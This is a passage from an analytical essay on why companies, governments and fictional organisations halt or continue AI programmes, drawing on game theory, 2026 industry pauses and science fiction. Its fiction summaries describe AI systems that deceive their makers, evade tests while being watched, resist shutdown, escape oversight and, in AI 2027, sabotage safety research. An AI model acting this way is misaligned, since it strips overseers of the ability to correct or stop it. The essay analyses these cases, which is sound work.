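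Executives may also keep going because they believe their company is more careful than its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. Anyone who believes this and trusts their own choices can conclude that leaving the race would make the world more dangerous. Amodei's alternative is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic sets an example that competitors copy. For instance, when job candidates choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, they tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice.

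Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company running this race is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He adds that it could set the same example from second place. Both points are fair, but a company far behind would probably attract fewer of the researchers and customers whose choices impress its competitors.

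### National competition

Companies can argue that even a joint pause would be useless if another country continued. Amodei wrote that deciding not to build AI could leave authoritarian powers in control of it. The argument has the same structure as the two-firm game, except that no court or regulator has authority over the countries involved.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later in September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. The voluntary White House Accord that he signed with AI companies a few days later set no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not change the speed of the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up.

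China's response was also hostile. Alberto quotes the state newspaper Global Times, which described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The US government feared that China would not slow down, and the Chinese government suspected that the United States wanted to slow only China, so both had reason to distrust the idea.

Fear of China is a better argument against a long halt than against a short one. A country with a lead of several months can use some of that time for safety work and stay ahead. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei made this argument in his second essay, and also wanted to slow China by other means. But companies also think about their lead over each other, which may be only weeks even if the United States is well ahead of China. A company that says it cannot slow down because of China may really be worried about an American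 competitor.

Distrust does not always rule out an agreement. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors visit their missile sites. AI would be harder to inspect than missiles, which inspectors can count, because software is easy to copy and move. The large data centres that train frontier models are easier to find, but an inspector would still have to work out what their computers were doing.

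### Why some companies paused alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work in 2026 without any agreement with their rivals. In the first version of the two-firm game, neither would have stopped. In Gan's model, laboratories cannot pause temporarily, because each chooses a fixed share of computing for the whole period.

Fudenberg and Koh come closest to predicting these pauses. When the risk is high, a firm with a clear lead can gain by slowing down briefly even if its rival keeps racing, because the leader's model determines how dangerous the frontier is. A firm that is behind gains nothing this way. Their account fits Anthropic, which appeared to be ahead, better than it fits every pause at OpenAI.

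OpenAI's pauses have a simpler explanation. In all three models of competition, every firm shares the loss from a disaster, but when an agent breaks into somebody's computers, the agent's owner suffers most of the consequences. In the first version of the game, a firm gets 30 if it races against a racing rival and 5 if it pauses. If racing on after an incident made that firm alone lose another 30 through lawsuits, staff departures and stricter rules, it would gain nothing by racing, so it would pause whatever its rival did. It would start again once it had repaired the fault and the extra loss had fallen below 25. This matches what OpenAI did in August and September.

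Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain this way. Amodei wrote that no security incident had caused it, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. One aim was to improve alignment, which means making the model behave as its developers intend. The other was to protect the model's weights from theft, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A thief who copied the weights could give a rival the benefit of the whole training run, so a leading company has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to improve its security first.

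Anthropic also lost little by delaying. In Gan's contest, a laboratory that falls six weeks behind two equal rivals sees its chance of winning the prize drop from 33% to about 31%, and its expected earnings fall by less than 4%. Anthropic's actual loss was probably even smaller, because it continued small-scale research and kept selling its products. It released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay.

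Outsiders cannot easily confirm the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it begins. However, the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement could have led to legal trouble. It therefore probably did move the date, at least five weeks before Amodei's essay made the delay widely known.

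Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but that doesn't show the cost either. Tech Trenches notes that a widely used stock index was adding the company at the close of trading, which forced many funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay.

Under a new policy, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has accepted about a sixth to a quarter of the delay it thinks everyone should face. A company would behave in roughly this way if it took the danger seriously but was still afraid of its rivals.

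## The same motives in fiction

Fictional organisations have most of the motives found in the real cases, from a board's worries about money to a government's fear of a foreign rival. A novelist can also reveal what a director privately wants, which outsiders seldom learn about a real company. These stories may influence what reporters, voters and officials expect when a real AI programme stops, but they are not evidence of why organisations stop them.

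### Cost: a machine that has to earn its keep

HARLIE, the computer in David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* (1972), is self-aware and can program itself, but it has cost its makers a lot of money. Novotny (2019), in *When Harlie Was One by David Gerrold*, explains that Carl Elzer, the newest director, and Dorne, the chairman, want to switch it off and sell the parts to recover some of the shareholders' investment. In the decision rule, the price of those parts belongs in c, because the company forgoes that money if it keeps HARLIE running.

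The directors tell David Auberson, the psychologist in charge, to prove that HARLIE can make a profit, although they have already made up their minds. The Lighthill report in Britain may also have followed a decision already made, if Haigh is right that the research council commissioned it to justify a cut.

HARLIE responds with 180,000 feet (about 55 kilometres) of printed specifications for a device that would have access to all knowledge and solve every problem. A board could hardly check such a promise before voting on it. Stanley Kroft, a major shareholder, bullies the directors into accepting the plan. But he is a poor judge of it, because he invented the process that made HARLIE possible and HARLIE has been writing to him in secret. The humans discover only later that the device would mainly benefit HARLIE.

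HARLIE had been connecting to computers outside the company and reprogramming them, and Auberson and his chief engineer worried that it was out of control. That was a better reason to stop the project than the directors' concern about money, yet Auberson and the engineer were trying to save it. If the directors had won, they would have stopped a dangerous machine for financial reasons rather than because of the danger.

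### Concealment: a robot nobody can identify

"Little Lost Robot", a story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), is about a secret government order that goes wrong. Scientists at a remote base are developing a drive for interstellar travel, which takes more than 80% of the government's research money. Their robots obey the First Law of Robotics, which forbids them to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. Staff sometimes work briefly in weak gamma radiation, which is safe for people but destroys robots' brains, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them.

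The government therefore has the manufacturer, U.S. Robots, supply twelve robots with only the first half of the First Law. It hides the change because many people oppose robots, and its only defence of them has been that the First Law is unbreakable. (IBM's sales executives had a similar but milder worry about customers who found computers threatening.) The company agrees because the government offers it a fortune and threatens to pass anti-robot laws if it refuses.

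A tired physicist then tells one of the altered robots, Nestor 10, to lose itself. It obeys by hiding among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it. The general in charge stops all work on the drive and lets nobody leave. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, advises him to destroy all 63. She points out that an altered robot could drop a weight over someone, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to.

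Her colleague Peter Bogert objects that the robots cost $30,000 each, or $1.89 million in total. The halt probably costs much more, since it holds up the government's largest research project for about two weeks. But the company would lose the robots and the government is paying for the delay, so Bogert has little reason to compare the two. Calvin also accuses him of protecting his chance to become permanent director of research. The general could have offered to buy the robots, though he would still have had to explain their disappearance to whoever was expecting them.

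Secrecy causes much of the trouble. The robots have no serial numbers, because these might have revealed which ones were different. Bogert is afraid to analyse the interviews on the base's computers in case the secret leaks. Calvin, the person best able to judge the risk, learns about the altered robots only after one has disappeared. When she threatens to tell the public, the general threatens her with prison.

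The search also shows how hard it is to test a machine that knows it is being tested. Calvin first has a weight fall towards a seated man, with a beam to knock it aside at the last moment. All 63 robots rush forward, including Nestor 10, which copies the others. She then tells the robots that electric cables in their path would kill them, expecting ordinary robots to try to save the man anyway and Nestor 10 to stay seated to protect itself. None of them moves, because one robot, presumably Nestor 10, has persuaded the rest that dying on the way would save nobody.

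For the last test, Calvin keeps the robots apart and tells them the rays in front of them are deadly gamma rays, when they are actually harmless infrared. The ordinary robots cannot tell the difference and stay where they are. Nestor 10 has learned physics at the base, so it recognises infrared and starts forward, expecting the others to do the same. Once identified, it tries to attack Calvin, and the physicist destroys it with real gamma rays.

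Afterwards the general agrees to destroy the other altered robots and use normal ones or do without. He had called the alteration necessary, but apparently it was only convenient. The people affected by the halt do not learn the reason for it. The cargo ship leaves with an official story to explain its delay, and an electrician at the base hears that the visitors want to design robots that can withstand gamma rays. He suspects that somebody has friends in Washington, which is wrong but a sensible guess for someone who knows only the cover story.

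### A programme that no longer serves its sponsor

In Lem's *GOLEM XIV*, the machine becomes too intelligent for its job. The book opens with the history of an imaginary American military programme, which *The Massachusetts Monster* (Bereś, 2015) describes as a failed scientific project. The Pentagon wants a computer that can plan strategy better than any general. A new agency receives $19 billion in its first year, and the project later costs $119 billion over three years.

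Lem describes several motives for continuing the programme, few of which depend on results. The Pentagon wants to keep money freed by a freeze on hydrogen bombs. The army and the navy compete even over this project. American intelligence has no sign of a Soviet equivalent, and Soviet scientists deny that one exists, but officials take this as proof of secrecy. If a report of a Soviet machine would also have convinced them, no news from Moscow could have slowed them down.

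A professor warns that a sufficiently advanced computer could question every value its makers had built into it. Officials dismiss him, and at first the tests support them because one model resists every attempt to subvert it. Then GOLEM XII refuses to work with a general after calculating his IQ. The government covers this up and later dismantles the machine. Its successor, GOLEM XIV, announces that it has no interest in the Pentagon's doctrine or America's position in the world, and does not change its mind when officers threaten to take it apart. Another new computer, Honest Annie, receives nine months of instruction and then stops answering.

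The press finds out and decides that GOLEM stands for "Government's Lamentable Expense of Money". Someone in the Pentagon, never identified, orders soldiers to destroy both machines, but the armed guards at the site refuse to allow it. Lem does not explain the order. It may have been meant to end an expensive failure or, since it came after the scandal broke, to destroy evidence.

After a two-year congressional investigation, the Pentagon formally lends the two computers to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for an unlimited time, so nobody has to admit that the programme is over. DARPA's leaders similarly let Strategic Computing fade away. Under the decision rule, the project is a complete technical success, but B has fallen to zero for the sponsor and is still high for a university. Several other prototypes are dismantled or badly damaged, partly because the manufacturers and the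 government are quarrelling about money.

### Loss of control: Colossus and the M-5

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a computer called Colossus controls America's nuclear missiles. The novel has no connection with the wartime codebreaking computers of that name, which were still secret. Colossus's designers have sealed it off so that no enemy can interfere with it, so its owners cannot interfere either. Soon after activation, it detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian, and the two machines begin to exchange mathematics that people can no longer follow. When the two governments cut the connection, the computers launch missiles, forcing the leaders to restore it. A secret attempt to disable the warheads also fails.

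The decisive choice in this story, to build a defence system that nobody can switch off, comes before anything has gone wrong. Colossus appeals to its buyers because a system that can't be switched off is a more convincing deterrent, but it also can't be halted when something does go wrong.

"The Ultimate Computer", a 1968 episode of *Star Trek*, has a more interesting mixture of motives. Captain Kirk's superiors order him to test the M-5, a computer that can run a starship with almost no crew. He dislikes the idea from the start and wonders whether he is simply afraid of losing his job. The M-5 performs brilliantly in its first exercise, and a senior officer jokes that Kirk is now useless. Then the machine treats a practice battle as a real one and kills the crew of another ship.

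Before that attack, an outsider could reasonably have attributed Kirk's doubts to self-interest, because he had the most to lose and objected before there was any evidence of a fault. Yet he was right about the machine. The same caution applies to judging the Navy's pilots and the Soviet ministries, since an official with a selfish reason to oppose a programme can still be right that it is a bad idea.

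The M-5's inventor, Richard Daystrom, has a motive for continuing like the one Barry Staw described. He had a great success at 24 and has spent decades trying to repeat it, building four earlier models that did not work properly. When Kirk wants the M-5 disconnected, Daystrom defends it. The machine also protects itself, and stops only after Kirk persuades it that it has committed murder.

### Policing: an agency with nothing to gain

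In William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer* (1984), companies may own AI systems, but an international force called the Turing police limits how intelligent the systems can become and erases any that start to make themselves smarter. Wintermute, an AI owned by a rich family's company, wants to join with another AI and escape these limits, so it secretly recruits a hacker called Case and several other people. Turing agents arrest Case, but Wintermute kills them before they can take him away.

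The Turing police get no share of the profits from AI, so B is zero for them and the decision rule always favours a halt, however useful the system might be. The US Commerce Department had similar incentives when it acted against Fable in 2026, but it also had to answer to a president who wanted American companies to beat China. Gibson's police seem to face no such pressure. Their weakness is that they depend on finding the humans who help an AI, and by the time they do, Wintermute's plan is well advanced.

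### Rivalry: companies and countries in a race

"Escape!", the story after "Little Lost Robot" in Asimov's collection, is about competition between two companies. Consolidated Robots has asked its most powerful computer to design an engine for interstellar travel, and the problem has wrecked the machine. Consolidated then offers U.S. Robots $100,000 to find out why no solution exists, or $200,000 and a quarter of the profits for a working engine. Executives at U.S. Robots suspect a plot to break their own computer, the Brain. But they accept because they expect Consolidated to need at least six years to build another machine, which gives them a chance to win the whole market.

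The company's experts think the problem broke the first computer because the solution would kill people, which a robot may not allow. Calvin therefore tells the Brain not to get excited if it comes to a part that involves death, because "we don't mind". She wants to stop the Brain from damaging itself, but she also loosens its most important safeguard in order to win a contract. The Brain reports no difficulty, which alarms her, and the company lets it build the ship anyway. The two men who test the ship survive, but they briefly cease to exist during the journey, which the Brain had accepted because Calvin had played down the importance of death.

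*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, shows countries under the same pressure. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-4 to do most of its AI research. OpenBrain's safety team finds inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 has deceived the company and has been undermining research that might expose it. An employee leaks the findings to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model, while a Chinese competitor is only about two months behind.

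The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee continues with quick repairs. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, and AI systems eventually kill almost everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, finds proof of the deception and returns to older, more transparent models. The United States keeps its lead by combining its companies' computing power, and humanity survives, but a few committee members have enormous power.

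The committee's position resembles the middle row of the two-firm game, where each side would pause if it could trust the other to pause too. *AI 2027* makes the dilemma clear, but it cannot show how likely either ending is, because its writers chose what followed each decision. They also said they were not recommending the slower ending.

### What fiction exaggerates and what it leaves out

| Work | Who wants a halt | Why | What stands in the way |
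|---|---|---|---|
| *When HARLIE Was One* | Two directors | Cost | A major shareholder |
| "Little Lost Robot" | The company's psychologist | Danger | The price of the robots and the need for secrecy |
| *Golem XIV* | An unidentified person in the Pentagon | Never explained | Armed guards |
| *Colossus* | Two governments | Loss of control | The computers' missiles |
| "The Ultimate Computer" | The ship's captain | Loss of control | The machine and its inventor |
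| *Neuromancer* | An international police force | Fear of an AI that improves itself | The AI and the people it hires |
| *AI 2027* | Safety researchers and some officials | Signs of deception | A foreign competitor |

Fictional machines tend to rebel suddenly. The M-5 goes from performing well to killing people within one episode, and Colossus starts making demands almost as soon as it is running. The real incidents of 2026 developed more slowly and were harder to interpret. Warning signs appeared weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and nothing suggests that the agents wanted to rule people.

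Stories also often leave the decision to shut down a machine to one brave person. In OpenAI's September incident, the training run continued after the alert partly because staff were unsure whether they should stop it. A scene in which an engineer looks up who has the authority to end a run would be less dramatic but closer to the real problem. Lem comes nearest to this with the guards who refuse an order from the Pentagon. The machines survive because of a disagreement over authority, not because of their own power.

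Fiction pays much less attention to the technical problems and shortages that practitioners described to Chappidi and Singh. Few novelists would write about a tool that lacked data and quietly lost its funding. The budget review by HARLIE's directors is an exception, but even that leads to a confrontation and a machine with godlike ambitions.

Fiction also seldom shows a disputed test like the one in DARPA's first speech programme. The audience of a story usually learns the truth. Calvin's third experiment identifies the right robot, and in *AI 2027* the committee that slows down finds its proof. Real decision-makers often have to stop or continue without learning what would have happened otherwise.

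Fiction has a selection effect much like the one in the incident records, because screenwriters choose rebellions over ordinary cancellations. Someone who knows about AI halts only from films and headlines will therefore overestimate how often danger is the reason.

### The chatbots that Facebook did not shut down in fear

In the summer of 2017, news sites around the world reported that Facebook had shut down two chatbots because they had invented a secret language. Some compared the chatbots to Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. The story also resembles the scene in *Colossus* in which two computers start a conversation that their makers cannot follow, and alarmed humans cut them off.

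The researchers' account was much less dramatic. Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and three colleagues had described the work that June in *Deal or No Deal?*. They wanted a program that could negotiate with people. Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each item was worth a different number of points to each player. The program first learned from negotiations between people. It then practised against a copy of itself, using reinforcement learning to get more points.

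When both programs changed during practice, they drifted into strings of repeated words, such as "to me to me to me". The scoring rewarded them for a good bargain but not for keeping to English, as Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained to the magazine *Fast Company*. He suggested that the repetition might be a kind of shorthand, in which saying a word five times could mean wanting five of something.

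The researchers solved this by letting only one of the two programs learn, which kept the conversation closer to ordinary language. Lewis told *Fast Company* that they were interested in bots that could talk to people. Batra later called the coverage irresponsible and said that changing the settings of an experiment was not the same as shutting down an AI.

The Facebook researchers' explanation is convincing, even though they had an interest in making their work sound harmless. They had published the problem and its solution weeks before the frightening headlines, so they did not invent the explanation in response. It also fits the way such training works. The researchers adjusted one experiment and continued their research, so they did not halt a programme.

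The false version spread partly because it contained real facts. The programs had departed from English, and the researchers had stopped them from doing so. Reporters then added that the researchers had acted out of fear, a motive familiar from fiction. No one can prove that a film gave reporters the idea, and the hope of attracting readers would be enough to explain it. But readers already knew this plot, which probably made the story easier to believe.

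### WarGames and President Reagan

*WarGames*, which opened in June 1983, is the best-known example of a film said to have changed government policy. In the film, the Air Force discovers that many officers would not launch nuclear missiles when ordered to, so it gives the job to a computer. A teenager breaks into the computer over the telephone and starts what he thinks is a game, but the machine prepares for a real war.

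*Dark Territory* (2016), Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, describes what happened next. President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on its opening weekend. A few days later, at a meeting about nuclear weapons, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers, known as NSDD-145.

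The film probably made a difference, because it led the president to ask a question that his officials had to answer. But it did not supply the knowledge behind the directive. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned in 1967 that outsiders could break into computers connected to a network, and the film's writers consulted him while working on the script. His warning had received little attention at the top of government for years before it reached the president through the film.

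Other events could have produced a similar directive. In the summer of 1983 a group of young people from Milwaukee became famous for breaking into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory and elsewhere. The National Security Agency also had something to gain, since the directive gave it a role in protecting computers outside the military and intelligence services. Congress objected, and in 1987 it gave responsibility for most unclassified government systems to a civilian agency. Fifteen months passed between Reagan's question and his signature, which was enough time for such influences to matter.

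Reagan's directive also had little to do with the decision in *WarGames* to let a computer control the missiles. It addressed break-ins like the teenager's. DARPA announced Strategic Computing the same year the film appeared. The film may have helped make government computers safer, but there is no sign that it stopped or slowed any work on military AI.

### A survey about killer robots

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter looked for a wider effect in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018). They surveyed Americans about films with frightening armed machines and about fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval. As an experiment within the survey, they reminded randomly chosen respondents of such films before asking their opinion of the weapons.

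People who had seen more of these films were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, but this comparison cannot show that the films changed their minds. People who already worry about dangerous machines may watch more films about them, which could explain the whole difference. Age, sex and interest in technology could also affect both what people watch and what they think about weapons.

The experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because random assignment made the groups similar apart from the reminder. Its results suggest that the reminder mainly affected people who had watched many such films, making them more opposed. This finding is narrower than the claim that science fiction turns the public against military AI. The experiment measured the effect of reminding people of films they had already seen, so it cannot show what they would have thought if they had never seen any.

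The survey also measured opinions immediately after the reminder, so the effect may have faded within days. Its respondents were members of the public, who do not decide whether a weapons programme continues. Their opinions could still reach those who do through elections or protests, as employees' opinions did at Google over Project Maven. But a general or minister has other information and a career at stake, and may react quite differently to the same film.
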